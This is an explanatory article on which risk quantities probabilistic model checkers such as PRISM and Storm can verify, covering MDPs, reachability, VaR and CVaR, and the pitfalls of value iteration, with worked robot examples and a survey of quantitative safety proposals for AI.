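# Which risk quantities probabilistic model checkers can verify

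## Markov models, accumulated cost and what a checker's answer guarantees

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to go wrong, or how much it will cost to run, from a mathematical model of its behaviour. The user writes down a finite set of states, the probabilities of moving between them and a precise question, and a program called a model checker works out the answer. Engineers use it on communication protocols, randomised algorithms, hardware that fails and needs repair, and robots that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards.

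A safety specification for such a system usually includes a numerical requirement, such as a failure probability below 0.01 or an average repair cost within a budget. These requirements can involve many different quantities, and existing programs handle some much better than others. For a few, a user can download a free tool, type a one-line query and get an answer with a proven error bound. For others, algorithms have been published but no tool implements them.

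### States, choices and costs

The simplest model is a Markov chain, which has a finite set of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and no choices. The probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice between actions in some states, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states S with an initial state s₀, a finite set of actions, and a function P. For an action α available in state s, P(s, α, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. The definition also includes labels such as "goal" or "crash", which let a query refer to sets of states. A Markov chain is then an MDP with exactly one action in every state.

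According to the manual for PRISM, one of the two main tools, the choices can represent either decisions that somebody wants to optimise or the behaviour of an unknown scheduler or environment that nobody controls.

A policy, also called a scheduler or strategy, is a rule that resolves the choices in an MDP. It may depend only on the current state, in which case it is memoryless, or on everything that has happened so far, and it may choose randomly. Once a policy is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. To ask for the probability of a crash in an MDP, one must therefore specify a policy or ask for the highest or lowest probability over all policies.

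The model also assigns a non-negative cost to each pair of a state and an action. The accumulated cost is the sum of these costs along a run until it reaches a goal, and it is random because the run is random. PRISM and Storm call it a reward, even when it measures energy, delay or damage. PRISM treats the expected cost as infinite whenever the probability of reaching the goal is below 1, so a policy that might never reach the goal cannot have a low expected cost.

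### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and can take one of two routes. The safe route costs 10 for certain. The risky route costs 4 with probability 0.9, when the road is clear, and 40 with probability 0.1, when something blocks it. In the PRISM language, which Storm also reads, the model looks like this:

```
mdp

module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 start, 1 clear, 2 blocked, 3 goal
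  [safe]    s=0 -> (s'=3);
  [risky]   s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [clear]   s=1 -> (s'=3);
  [blocked] s=2 -> (s'=3);
  [done]    s=3 -> true;
endmodule

rewards "cost"
  [safe]    true : 10;
  [clear]   true : 4;
  [blocked] true : 40;
endrewards

label "goal" = s=3;
```

The model needs states 1 and 2 because a cost is attached to an action and cannot depend on the action's outcome. The robot first finds out whether the road is clear and then incurs the cost.

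There are two deterministic policies. "Always safe" gives a cost of 10 with probability 1. "Always risky" gives a cost of 4 with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1. A policy that takes the risky route with probability p gives a cost of 4 with probability 0.9p, 10 with probability 1 − p, and 40 with probability 0.1p. Each policy therefore yields one cost distribution, and every risk quantity is a number computed from that distribution.

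| | Always safe | Always risky | Fair coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Probability of a cost above 20 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Average cost over the worst tenth of outcomes | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Highest possible cost | 10 | 40 | 40 |

The risky route has the lower expected cost, at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.6. The safe route is better on the other three measures, including the average over the worst tenth, which is an instance of conditional value-at-risk. The choice of quantity therefore determines which behaviour counts as acceptable.

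### Every policy or some policy

A bound such as "expected cost at most 8" can be read in two ways in an MDP. A universal query is true if every policy meets the bound, and an existential query is true if at least one policy does. For the robot, the universal query is false because the safe route has a cost of 10, and the existential query is true because the risky route has an expected cost of 7.6.

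PRISM normally checks a bound against every policy, so `P<0.01 [ F "error" ]` is true only if the probability of ever reaching an error state is below 0.01 under all of them. With the keyword `multi`, PRISM instead checks whether a single policy exists that meets all the listed bounds. Suppose the robot's expected cost must be at most 8 and its probability of meeting the blocked road at most 0.09. Always taking the safe route breaks the cost limit, and always taking the risky route breaks the probability limit. Taking the risky route with probability 0.85 and the safe route otherwise meets both, with an expected cost of 7.96 and a probability of 0.085. The answer to an existential query can therefore depend on whether the robot may choose its route at random.

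A checker cannot try every policy because there are infinitely many, so it computes the maximum or minimum value over all of them. Every policy satisfies an upper limit exactly when the maximum does, and at least one policy satisfies it exactly when the minimum does. Volk and colleagues note that a memoryless, deterministic policy attains the maximum probability of reaching a set of states, which leaves only finitely many candidates. They add that other quantities, such as the probability of reaching a goal within a cost budget, need policies that remember the past. Much of the difference in difficulty between risk quantities comes from whether they need such memory.

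"The model is safe" is a universal claim, meaning that it must hold under every policy. If the choices represent an environment or the order in which parallel processes run, nobody can guarantee that a favorable case will occur, so one bad policy refutes the claim. If the choices belong to the robot, an existential answer shows that a safe controller is possible, but not that the installed controller is safe. The universal reading can be too strict, because "every policy" includes policies that react to facts the real controller could never observe.

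A designer who already knows the controller can apply it to the MDP and check the resulting Markov chain, where universal and existential queries coincide. A controller that is optimal by one measure may be well short of optimal by another, and a separate check is needed to find out by how much. Volk and colleagues checked a known policy in this way for Orchard, a cooperative children's game in which the players roll a die and try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The policy that maximises the chance of winning picks all the cherries with probability 0.7726, while a policy that aims at the cherries reaches 0.9121.

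### A yes, a number, or a number with a guaranteed error

The least informative answer a checker gives is a yes or no to whether a quantity meets a threshold. A numerical query returns a value. For example, `R{"cost"}min=? [ F "goal" ]` returns 7.6 for the robot. Some algorithms, called sound, return a value that provably lies within a stated error of the true one, such as 0.000001.

Many numerical answers lack this. The standard method is value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes each state's value from those of its successors until the values settle. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, note that most participants in tool competitions use variants of it. For the robot, it reaches the exact values. All values start at 0. The first pass sets the clear road to 4 and the blocked road to 40. The second sets the start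 to the smaller of 10 and 7.6, and the third changes nothing.

Models with loops are harder because the values may keep rising slowly for a very long time. By default, PRISM stops when the relative change between two successive passes is below 10⁻⁶, but a small change does not guarantee a small error. Suppose the robot is in a state that it leaves with probability one in ten million per step, half the time for a harmful state and half the time for home. The true probability of harm is 0.5, but the first pass of value iteration raises the estimate only from 0 to 0.00000005. A rule that stops at absolute changes below 10⁻⁶ would end the calculation there. Under PRISM's default rule, the run would instead reach the limit of 10,000 iterations and end with an error message. According to the manual, premature convergence is still a risk, and interval iteration, which approaches the true value from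 below and above, can avoid it.

Value iteration that starts at zero approaches the maximum probability of harm from below, so if it stops too early, the result is lower than the true probability.

Volk and colleagues show how precision affects Storm's result for Orchard. At the default precision of 10⁻⁶, Storm computes a best winning probability of 0.6314. When the precision is loosened to 0.1, it returns 0.5815, which is about 0.05 too low but still within the requested tolerance.

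A checker's yes or no can be wrong if the number it is based on contains an error. Suppose the probability of the blocked road must be strictly below 0.1. Under the risky policy it is exactly 0.1, so the correct answer is no, but a computed value of 0.0999999 would give a yes. Settling such a case takes exact arithmetic, because any error margin above zero would include values on both sides of the threshold. PRISM has an engine for exact arithmetic, although the manual restricts its use to relatively small models. Most sound methods also leave a tiny error outside their stated bound, because their proofs ignore rounding and ordinary computer arithmetic cannot store numbers such as 0.1 exactly.

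### PRISM and Storm

Development of PRISM, the older of the two main tools, began in Birmingham in 1998. In *PRISM*, a talk for a test-of-time award, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024) counted twelve types of model and more than 400 case studies. The software is free and open source, with a graphical interface and a command line. The current version, 4.11, released on 9 October 2026, extends support for total and discounted costs and adds linear programming as a way to solve MDPs in one of its engines (PRISM, 2026). The previous major line, 4.10, dates from January 2026.

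Storm, also open source, is about a decade old and emphasizes speed and use from Python. The queries listed on Storm's website include reachability probabilities, expected accumulated costs, long-run averages, conditional probabilities and multi-objective analysis. Version 1.13.0, released on 16 May 2026, added, among other things, bounded checking of models whose probabilities are intervals. Storm (2026) announced the newest release, 1.14.0, on 20 August. Sound computation has been available for much longer. Storm (2020) introduced optimistic value iteration in version 1.5.0 and made it the default algorithm for sound computations. Whether a result carries a guarantee still depends on the method and settings used, so anyone who cites a result should record both.

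### How to grade a quantity

Whether a specification writer can rely on a risk quantity depends partly on its availability and on whether the available method is sound in the sense above. We describe availability with three labels. "Released tool" means that a user can install a public release and ask for the quantity directly. "Research prototype" means that researchers have written code for it, typically for a paper's experiments, but the code is not part of such a release. "Theory only" means that there is an algorithm or a proof but no known implementation.

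The remaining fact is how large a model somebody has actually handled, which a state count measures only roughly. The number of states grows as the product of the variables' ranges, so ten variables with ten values each allow up to ten billion states. Orchard, with four trees of four fruits, is a small model with 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. Storm can store those transitions as a decision diagram, a compressed graph, with only 946 nodes, and it can merge equivalent states to shrink the model by 95%. Regular structure can save a lot of memory, so two models with the same number of states may need very different amounts. As a rule of thumb, PRISM's manual says that the engine that stores the model as an ordinary sparse matrix can handle models about a tenth the size of those the default engine can. Some risk measures also require the model to keep track of the cost so far, and that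 extra variable multiplies the number of states.

All of these grades apply only to the model. A sound answer of 7.6 means that the expected cost in the four-state model is 7.6, but it is not evidence that something blocks the real road one time in ten. If the true frequency is q, the risky route costs 4 + 36q on average, which exceeds 10 when q is above one sixth. At one time in five the expected cost is 11.2, and the recommendation reverses even though the computation is correct. PRISM checks that the probabilities for each command lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. It takes data and engineering judgement to decide whether they are the right probabilities and whether the model leaves out a third way for the trip to go wrong.

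## The risk measures that safety specifications ask for

Most numerical safety requirements limit the probability of an unwanted event. Others limit an expected loss, and bank regulation relies on an average over the worst losses.

### Limits in standards and in proposals for AI

Functional-safety standards apply to electronic and software systems whose failure could injure people. In IEC 61508, the general standard, each safety function has a safety integrity level, and a higher level means a lower permitted probability of dangerous failure. The target is a probability of dangerous failure per demand for equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as a shutdown valve, and a rate of dangerous failure per hour for equipment that works continuously.

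A model checker can check limits on the probability of failure per demand or per hour. For a limit per demand, the modeller starts the model at the moment of the demand and asks for the probability of reaching a failure state. For a limit per hour, the modeller also needs an operating time. If a system fails with probability 10⁻⁶ in each hour, independently of the other hours, the probability of at least one failure in 10,000 hours is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 0.01. Limits on individual risk similarly cap the probability that a particular person dies in an accident in a given year, so a system that endangers several people needs a limit for each of them.

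A single probability limit doesn't account for how bad a failure is. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points to the societal risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. A similar curve for the robot might allow a cost above 12 with probability at most 0.2 and a cost above 20 with probability at most 0.05. The safe route meets both limits, but the risky route meets only the first because it costs 40 with probability 0.1. Each point on the curve is an ordinary probability limit, so a fixed policy can be checked with one query per point.

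In 2014, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value-at-risk with conditional value-at-risk as the measure of market risk in its guidelines, according to *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017). Bankers usually call the newer measure expected shortfall.

The most explicit proposal for AI systems comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, who want developers of safety-critical AI to supply a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted set. On their scale of verifiers from 0 to 10, a verifier that produces a sound upper bound on the probability of failure reaches level 9, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and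 check.

Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification could be written in PCTL, a temporal logic that PRISM also supports, or as a set of linear inequalities between reachability probabilities. One such inequality would be P(injury) + 0.1 × P(damage) ≤ 0.01. Its left-hand side is also an expected cost if the first injury costs 1 and the first damage costs 0.1, so the proposal covers some limits on expected cost as well as limits on probability. It excludes unbounded quantities, because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then have nothing left to optimise. Dalrymple and colleagues don't mention value-at-risk or conditional value-at-risk, but their formal definition would allow either one for a cost with a known maximum, since dividing by the maximum gives a number between 0 and 1.

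Later proposals mostly keep to probabilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) suggests rejecting an AI system's proposed action whenever an estimated bound on the action's probability of causing harm is too high. This bound holds only with some probability, so it is weaker than a model checker's sound bounds. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the thesis of a British government research programme, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. In the May 2026 version, Ammann keeps a limit relative to doing nothing and wants the people affected to deliberate about acceptable levels of risk. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) has a related threshold on the additional harm from releasing a prediction rather than withholding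 it.

Some of these comparisons with inaction are harder to check than others. The increase in the probability of harm takes only two ordinary queries and a subtraction. The probability that the controller harms somebody who would otherwise have been fine generally can't be determined from an MDP, which gives the probabilities under each policy separately and contains no information about how the same accident would have unfolded under both. For example, if harm has probability 0.1 whether or not the controller acts, the increase is zero, but the controller might be saving some people and injuring others. The probability that it harms somebody who would otherwise have been fine could then be anything from 0 to 0.1.

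A few documents use expected harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out an argument that the expected large-scale harm from an AI assistant does not exceed a threshold. Actual company policies can be much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 0% on two criteria for quantifying its risk tolerance because the company refers to "severe harm" without defining it or attaching a probability. One criterion requires the product of severity and probability, which is also an expected loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares quantitative bounds with the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors but describes current methods as impractical for frontier AI.

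### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Let X be the accumulated cost under a fixed policy, and let α be a level between 0 and 1. The value-at-risk at level α is

VaR_α(X) = min { v : P(X ≤ v) ≥ α }.

The value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest budget that covers the cost with probability at least α. On the risky route, a budget of 4 is enough with probability exactly 0.9, so the VaR at level 0.9 is 4. At level 0.91, it rises to 40.

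A limit on VaR is equivalent to a limit on probability, because VaR_α(X) ≤ b holds exactly when P(X > b) ≤ 1 − α. Engineers call this a chance constraint. It limits the probability that the cost exceeds b, but not the size of the excess.

The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction 1 − α of outcomes. With discrete costs, this fraction often ends in the middle of an outcome. Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, handles this by counting only the part of the outcome that is needed to fill the fraction. With v = VaR_α(X), the formula is

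CVaR_α(X) = [ Σ_{x > v} x · P(X = x) + (1 − α − P(X > v)) · v ] / (1 − α).

The sum contains all outcomes worse than v. The second term adds just enough of outcome v to bring the total probability to 1 − α.

Meggendorfer illustrates this with costs of 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9, with probabilities of 20%, 35%, 25%, 5% and 15% respectively. The worst 40% of outcomes include all of the 8s and 9s, which total 20%, and 20 of the 25 percentage points at cost 7. The CVaR at level 0.6 is therefore (0.15 × 9 + 0.05 × 8 + 0.20 × 7) / 0.4 = 7.875. Averaging over all outcomes of 7 or more would give about 7.78, and averaging over only those above 7 would give 8.75.

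For the robot's risky route at level 0.9, the worst tenth of outcomes is the blocked road, so the CVaR is 40. At level 0.8, the worst fifth of outcomes is half blocked road and half clear road, so the CVaR is (0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.2 = 22. For any level α up to 0.9, the CVaR is 4 + 3.6 / (1 − α).

| Level α | VaR, risky route | CVaR, risky route | Both measures, safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 8.5 | 10 |
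| 0.4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

The risky route has the lower mean cost, 7.6, and the lower VaR at 0.9. The safe route has the lower CVaR at every level above 0.4. The level α determines how much weight the specification gives to bad outcomes. CVaR approaches the mean as α approaches 0, and the highest possible cost as α approaches 1.

The two measures also respond differently to small errors in q, the probability that the road is blocked. At level 0.9, the VaR of the risky route is 4 if q is at most 0.1 and 40 otherwise. The CVaR is 4 + 360q for q up to 0.1 and 40 above that, so an error of 0.001 in q changes it by at most 0.36. A numerical method with a small guaranteed error in its probabilities can therefore bound the CVaR closely here, but when q is near 0.1 it may not be able to determine whether the VaR is 4 or 40.

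For a yes-or-no failure, CVaR adds little. If a failure has probability p and a loss of 1, and p is at most 1 − α, the CVaR is p / (1 − α), so limiting the CVaR is the same as limiting p. A probability limit can therefore be adequate for a valve that either closes or does not.

Papers define the CVaR level differently, so readers should check the notation before comparing published values. *Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng, uses the level α as above. Meggendorfer uses the tail fraction 1 − α, as do Majumdar and Pavone, so what they would call CVaR at 0.1 is CVaR at level 0.9 here. Confusing the two can reverse a decision, because at level 0.1 the risky route has a CVaR of 8, which is better than the safe route's 10.

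### The coherence axioms and a pair of faults

In 1999, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four conditions that a sensible measure of financial risk should meet. A measure that meets all four is coherent. Majumdar and Pavone carry the conditions over to robots by imagining a certification agency that demands a deposit ρ(X) from the owner of a robot with uncertain cost X. For costs X and Y, the conditions are:

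- Monotonicity: if X is at most Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). A robot that is never more expensive needs no larger deposit.
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any fixed amount c. A certain extra charge of 5 raises the deposit by 5.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(bX) = bρ(X) for any b ≥ 0. Stating the costs in cents instead of euros multiplies the deposit by 100.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.

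The expected cost, the highest possible cost and CVaR are all coherent. VaR fails subadditivity, as an example with two independent faults can show, but meets the other three conditions.

Suppose two independent faults each occur with probability 0.04 and cause a loss of 100. Each fault has a VaR of 0 at level 0.95, because its loss is 0 with probability 0.96. The probability that neither fault occurs is 0.96² = 0.9216, which is below 0.95, so the VaR of the pair is greater than 0. Both faults occur with probability 0.0016, so the total loss is at most 100 with probability 0.9984. The VaR of the pair is therefore 100, although the separate VaRs add up to 0.

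The CVaR of one fault is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. For the pair, the worst 5% consists of the double fault and part of the single-fault cases, so the CVaR is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2, well below the two individual CVaRs' sum of 160.

An engineer who approves components separately would pass both under a requirement of zero VaR at level 0.95, but the system made from them would fail. If each component's CVaR is at most 80, the system's CVaR is at most 160, even if the faults are not independent. If a common cause always produced both faults together, the system's CVaR would be exactly 160. Its VaR would fall back to 0, so the common cause would look like an improvement by that measure.

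Probability limits can also be combined if the combined limit is allowed to be larger. The chance that at least one of the two faults occurs is at most 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, however the faults are related. The whole may therefore not meet the 0.95 level even when each part does.

### The case for coherent measures in robotics

Majumdar and Pavone begin with the weaknesses of the usual alternatives to CVaR. A passenger would not be reassured that a self-driving car avoids crashes on average, and a car that must never crash under any circumstances could not drive at all. Designers can try to fix the average by giving crashes a very large penalty, but badly chosen penalties can produce irrational behavior. CVaR is an adjustable compromise between the average and the worst case.

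One example against VaR compares two controllers at a tail fraction of 0.3. The first costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. The second has the lower VaR, 1.99 against 2, because VaR is the cost at which the worst 30% of outcomes begins, however large the costs beyond it. The first has the lower CVaR, which averages the costs over that 30%.

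In a less extreme example from Elsayed-Aly and colleagues, a robot crosses a map with mud and scattered nails. A step through mud always costs 3. A step through nails costs 5 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 1, assuming the normal step cost applies. The mean cost of a step through nails is 1.8, which is lower than the cost of mud, but its CVaR at level 0.7 is higher, at (0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.3, or about 3.67.

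A limit on CVaR also offers some protection against underestimated probabilities in the model. Every coherent measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, this set contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1 / (1 − α). At level 0.8 the factor is 5, so the probability of the blocked road may rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The expected cost then becomes 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 4 = 22, which is the CVaR from the table.

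The CVaR can be wrong if the model omits an outcome or misstates its severity. If a blocked road costs 400 rather than the modelled 40, the CVaR at 0.9 is 400, while the probability of a cost above 20 is still 0.1. To use the tail average, the modeller has to know how bad the rare outcomes are, and there is the least data on these. Even their frequency is hard to establish. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a vehicle that drives a million miles without needing intervention and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a vehicle that failed once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of completing that test without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles, and a test without failures provides no data on their average severity.

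Probability limits are also vulnerable to bad models. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that provably satisfies its specification in the model then satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is only about 0.905, so a proof that failure has probability below one in a million in the model would give a much weaker guarantee for the real system.

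A stronger reason to prefer a probability limit is that it is easier to audit. An inspector needs a list of unacceptable states, a permitted probability and an argument that the model is adequate. CVaR also requires a common scale for all the harms. Majumdar and Pavone assume this explicitly and express every cost in money. Anyone who specifies a CVaR limit for collisions must therefore put a price on a broken arm, and people who agree on the maximum probability of a collision may disagree on that price.

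Majumdar and Pavone concede that subadditivity is not always relevant. A humanoid robot may have one penalty for leaning and another for looking in the wrong direction. It cannot perform these two tasks separately, so it is unclear what their separate risks would mean. Subadditivity has a clearer meaning for decisions such as whether to deploy two robots or how to divide a risk budget between components. CVaR is the better choice when severities vary widely and the modeller has a defensible scale for them. For a short list of events that are all unacceptable, a probability limit is enough and much easier to explain.

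### Risk over the whole run or at every step

The measures so far summarise the total cost of a complete run, as assessed at the start. A controller that makes several decisions can also reassess the risk during the run, and the new assessment may contradict the earlier one.

Suppose the customer cancels the job with probability 0.5 before the robot leaves, in which case the cost is 0. The robot must plan in advance which route to take if the job goes ahead, and it chooses the plan that minimises CVaR at level 0.5. Before the customer decides, the worst half of outcomes is exactly the cases where the job goes ahead. Their average cost is 7.6 on the risky route and 10 on the safe one, so the robot plans to take the risky route. Once the customer confirms the job, the worst half of the remaining outcomes on the risky route has an average cost of (0.1 × 40 + 0.4 × 4) / 0.5 = 11.2, so the robot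 now prefers the safe route.

This violates time consistency. A way of assessing risk is time-consistent if a plan that is at least as good in every situation that can arise at the next step is also at least as good now. Here the plans are equal after a cancellation and the safe route is better after a confirmation, so the safe route should have been at least as good from the start. Majumdar and Pavone also want decisions to be independent of scenarios that the robot knows can no longer occur. The plan made in advance violates this because it depends on a cancellation that did not happen.

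A nested risk measure avoids the contradiction by applying a one-step measure again and again, beginning at the end of the run. For an MDP, the calculation resembles value iteration, with the expectation over the next state replaced by its CVaR:

V(s) = min over actions a of [ cost(s, a) + CVaR_α of V(s′) ],

where s′ is the random next state and V is 0 at the goal. In the cancellation example, the nested value is 10 for the safe route and 11.2 for the risky one, and the preference is the same before and after the customer confirms. The calculation also needs no record of past costs.

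However, the value of a nested measure is harder to interpret. Suppose the robot takes the risky route twice, with independent road conditions. The total cost is 8 with probability 0.81, 44 with probability 0.18 and 80 with probability 0.01. The CVaR at 0.9 of this total is (0.01 × 80 + 0.09 × 44) / 0.1 = 47.6. The nested measure assigns 40 to each trip, for a total of 80. For ten trips it would be 400, the cost if the road is blocked every time, which has probability 10⁻¹⁰. Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested measures for sequential decisions but leave open whether the loss of interpretability can be avoided.

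The nested value can also be too low. Suppose a robot goes to one of two sites with equal probability. At the first site, the cost is 20 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0. At the second, it is always 10. At level 1/3, the CVaR is 10 at either site, so the nested value at the start is also 10. Over the whole run, however, a cost of 20 has probability 1/6 and a cost of 10 has probability 1/2, so the CVaR is (20/6 + 10/2) / (2/3) = 12.5. A nested value of 10 therefore does not prove that the CVaR of the total cost is at most 10, and a specification that limits CVaR has to state which of the two it means.

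## Probability of reaching a harmful state

Limits on failure per demand, failure per hour and individual risk all concern the probability that a run ever enters a harmful state. Model checkers handle this probability better than any other quantity in a safety specification. PRISM and Storm both compute it with a one-line query, and most methods for other risk measures build on the same algorithms.

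### The query and its equations

Suppose the robot does harm whenever it meets the blocked road. The modeller adds `label "bad" = s=2;` to the model and asks:

```
Pmax=? [ F "bad" ]
```

The letter `F` means "at some point". The query returns the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a bad state. For the robot this is 0.1, on the risky route, and the corresponding `Pmin` query returns 0. According to Storm's *Properties* page, a numerical query on an MDP has to specify either `Pmax` or `Pmin`. For an upper limit such as `P<=0.05 [ F "bad" ]`, Storm uses the maximum unless the user specifies otherwise.

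Let x_s be the highest probability of reaching a bad state from state s. These numbers satisfy the Bellman equations:

- x_s = 1 if s is bad.
- x_s = 0 if no path leads from s to a bad state.
- x_s = max over actions α of Σ_{s′} P(s, α, s′) · x_{s′} for every other state.

In the robot model, x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₃ = 0. At the start, x₀ = max(x₃, 0.9 · x₁ + 0.1 · x₂) = max(0, 0.1) = 0.1.

The equations need the rule for states that cannot reach harm. The goal state only leads back to itself, so without that rule its equation would be x₃ = x₃, which every number satisfies. The true probabilities are the smallest solution of the equations. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, call the other solutions spurious fixed points. If the rule is missing, setting every x to 1 is always one of these spurious solutions.

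### Solving the equations

A checker begins with a graph search that works backwards from the harmful states and marks every state that can reach one. Unmarked states have probability 0 of reaching a harmful state. A slightly longer search finds the states from which some policy reaches a harmful state with probability 1. Both searches use only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are, so they involve no rounding. If the requirement is that harm must be impossible, the checker can stop here.

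The checker must calculate the probabilities for the remaining states. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's survey *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) lists value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming as the standard techniques, and attributes value iteration's popularity to its speed and its ability to handle large models.

To compute the maximum probability of reaching a harmful state, value iteration starts by assigning 1 to harmful states and 0 to all others. After k passes, the value x_s is the highest probability of reaching a harmful state from state s within k steps, so the values approach the true probabilities from below.

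Policy iteration starts with any policy and solves a system of linear equations to find its probability of harm from each state. It then switches actions wherever doing so increases this probability, and repeats both steps until no switch does. If the robot's initial policy is "always safe", the first value is 0. Taking the risky route raises it to 0.1, so the algorithm switches to that route and then finds no further improvement. The process ends because an MDP has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies.

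Linear programming replaces each maximum with one inequality per action. The program minimises the sum of all x_s, subject to x_s ≥ Σ_{s′} P(s, α, s′) · x_{s′} for every available action α. For the robot, this gives the smallest x₀ that is at least 0 and at least 0.1. Linear programming takes polynomial time, whereas value iteration can need exponentially many passes (Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe, 2026, *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*). On common benchmarks, however, value iteration is often faster than general-purpose linear programming software.

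### Deadlines and temporal logic

Many requirements include a deadline, such as a limit on the probability of failure within 100 steps. In the query, `F<=100` replaces `F`. Since k passes of value iteration give the probability of harm within k steps, the checker makes exactly 100 passes. It doesn't have to decide when to stop, and only rounding can cause an error. A limit on accumulated cost instead of steps requires a more complex method, because different runs accumulate cost at different rates.

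Other requirements concern the order of events. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses these by combining operators such as `F` and `G` ("always"). For example, an alarm that is never followed by a repair is written `F ("alarm" & G !"repaired")`, where `!` means "not". Reaching a particular state of the original model doesn't show that this has happened, so the checker adds memory to track earlier events.

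In this case, one bit is enough to record whether an alarm is awaiting repair. An alarm switches it on and a repair switches it off. Adding the bit to the MDP at most doubles the number of states. The checker then looks for end components, which are sets of states and actions within which a policy can stay forever and still move between all the states. If the bit is on throughout an end component, a policy that stays there never answers the alarm. The highest probability that an alarm is never answered is therefore the highest probability of reaching such a component, which the checker can compute with an ordinary reachability query.

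Checking a general LTL formula involves an automaton that can be very large. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, the time needed to check an MDP against a formula in PRISM's logic grows polynomially with the size of the MDP but doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

### Why value iteration can stop far from the truth

Without a deadline, value iteration needs a stopping rule. The usual rules are based only on how much the last pass changed the values, and they can stop the iteration too early even in a model with 41 states.

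Suppose a robot leaves its dock and turns left or right with equal probability. Each corridor has 19 doors, with a staircase where the robot falls at the end of the left one and the goal at the end of the right one. The robot gets through each door with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to the dock to start again. It is certain to reach the end of one corridor eventually, and the corridors differ only in where they end, so the probability of a fall is exactly 0.5.

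Value iteration starts with 1 at the staircase and 0 everywhere else. The values then spread back along the left corridor:

| Pass | State that changes | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | last door on the left | 0.5 |
| 2 | the door before it | 0.25 |
| 10 | tenth door from the staircase | 0.00098 |
| 19 | first door on the left | 0.0000019 |
| 20 | dock | 0.00000095 |

The 20th pass changes no value by more than 10⁻⁶. Stopping at that point gives a probability of about one in a million that the robot falls on a given trip, but the true probability is one half.

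A rule based on relative change does better but also fails. After the 20th pass, the dock's value rises slightly with each pass. The relative change drops below 10⁻⁶ after about 770,000 passes, when the value is about 0.19. PRISM would reach its default limit of 10,000 passes first.

The corridor follows a pattern that Haddad and Monmege published in 2014. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues conclude in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) that value iteration can be arbitrarily wrong under either rule, however small the threshold. Quatmann and Katoen report in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) that the problem also affects practical benchmarks.

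Stopping early can make a system look either more dangerous or safer than it is. For the Orchard game, Storm returned 0.5815 instead of 0.6314 as the highest probability of winning, which understates the players' chances. If Volk and colleagues had asked for the lowest probability of losing, which is 0.3686, the same method would again have approached the answer from below and could have made the game look safer than it is.

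### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration adds a second sequence that approaches the answer from above. The method starts this sequence at 1 for every state except those that the graph search has already settled as safe, and updates it with the same equations. In the corridor, the upper value at the dock after k passes is one minus the probability that the robot has reached the goal within k steps. After 20 passes, the lower value is 0.00000095 and the upper value is 0.99999905, so the user can see that the calculation has hardly begun. The two values come within 10⁻⁶ of each other after about 22 million passes, which is practical for 41 states but would take too long for 41 million.

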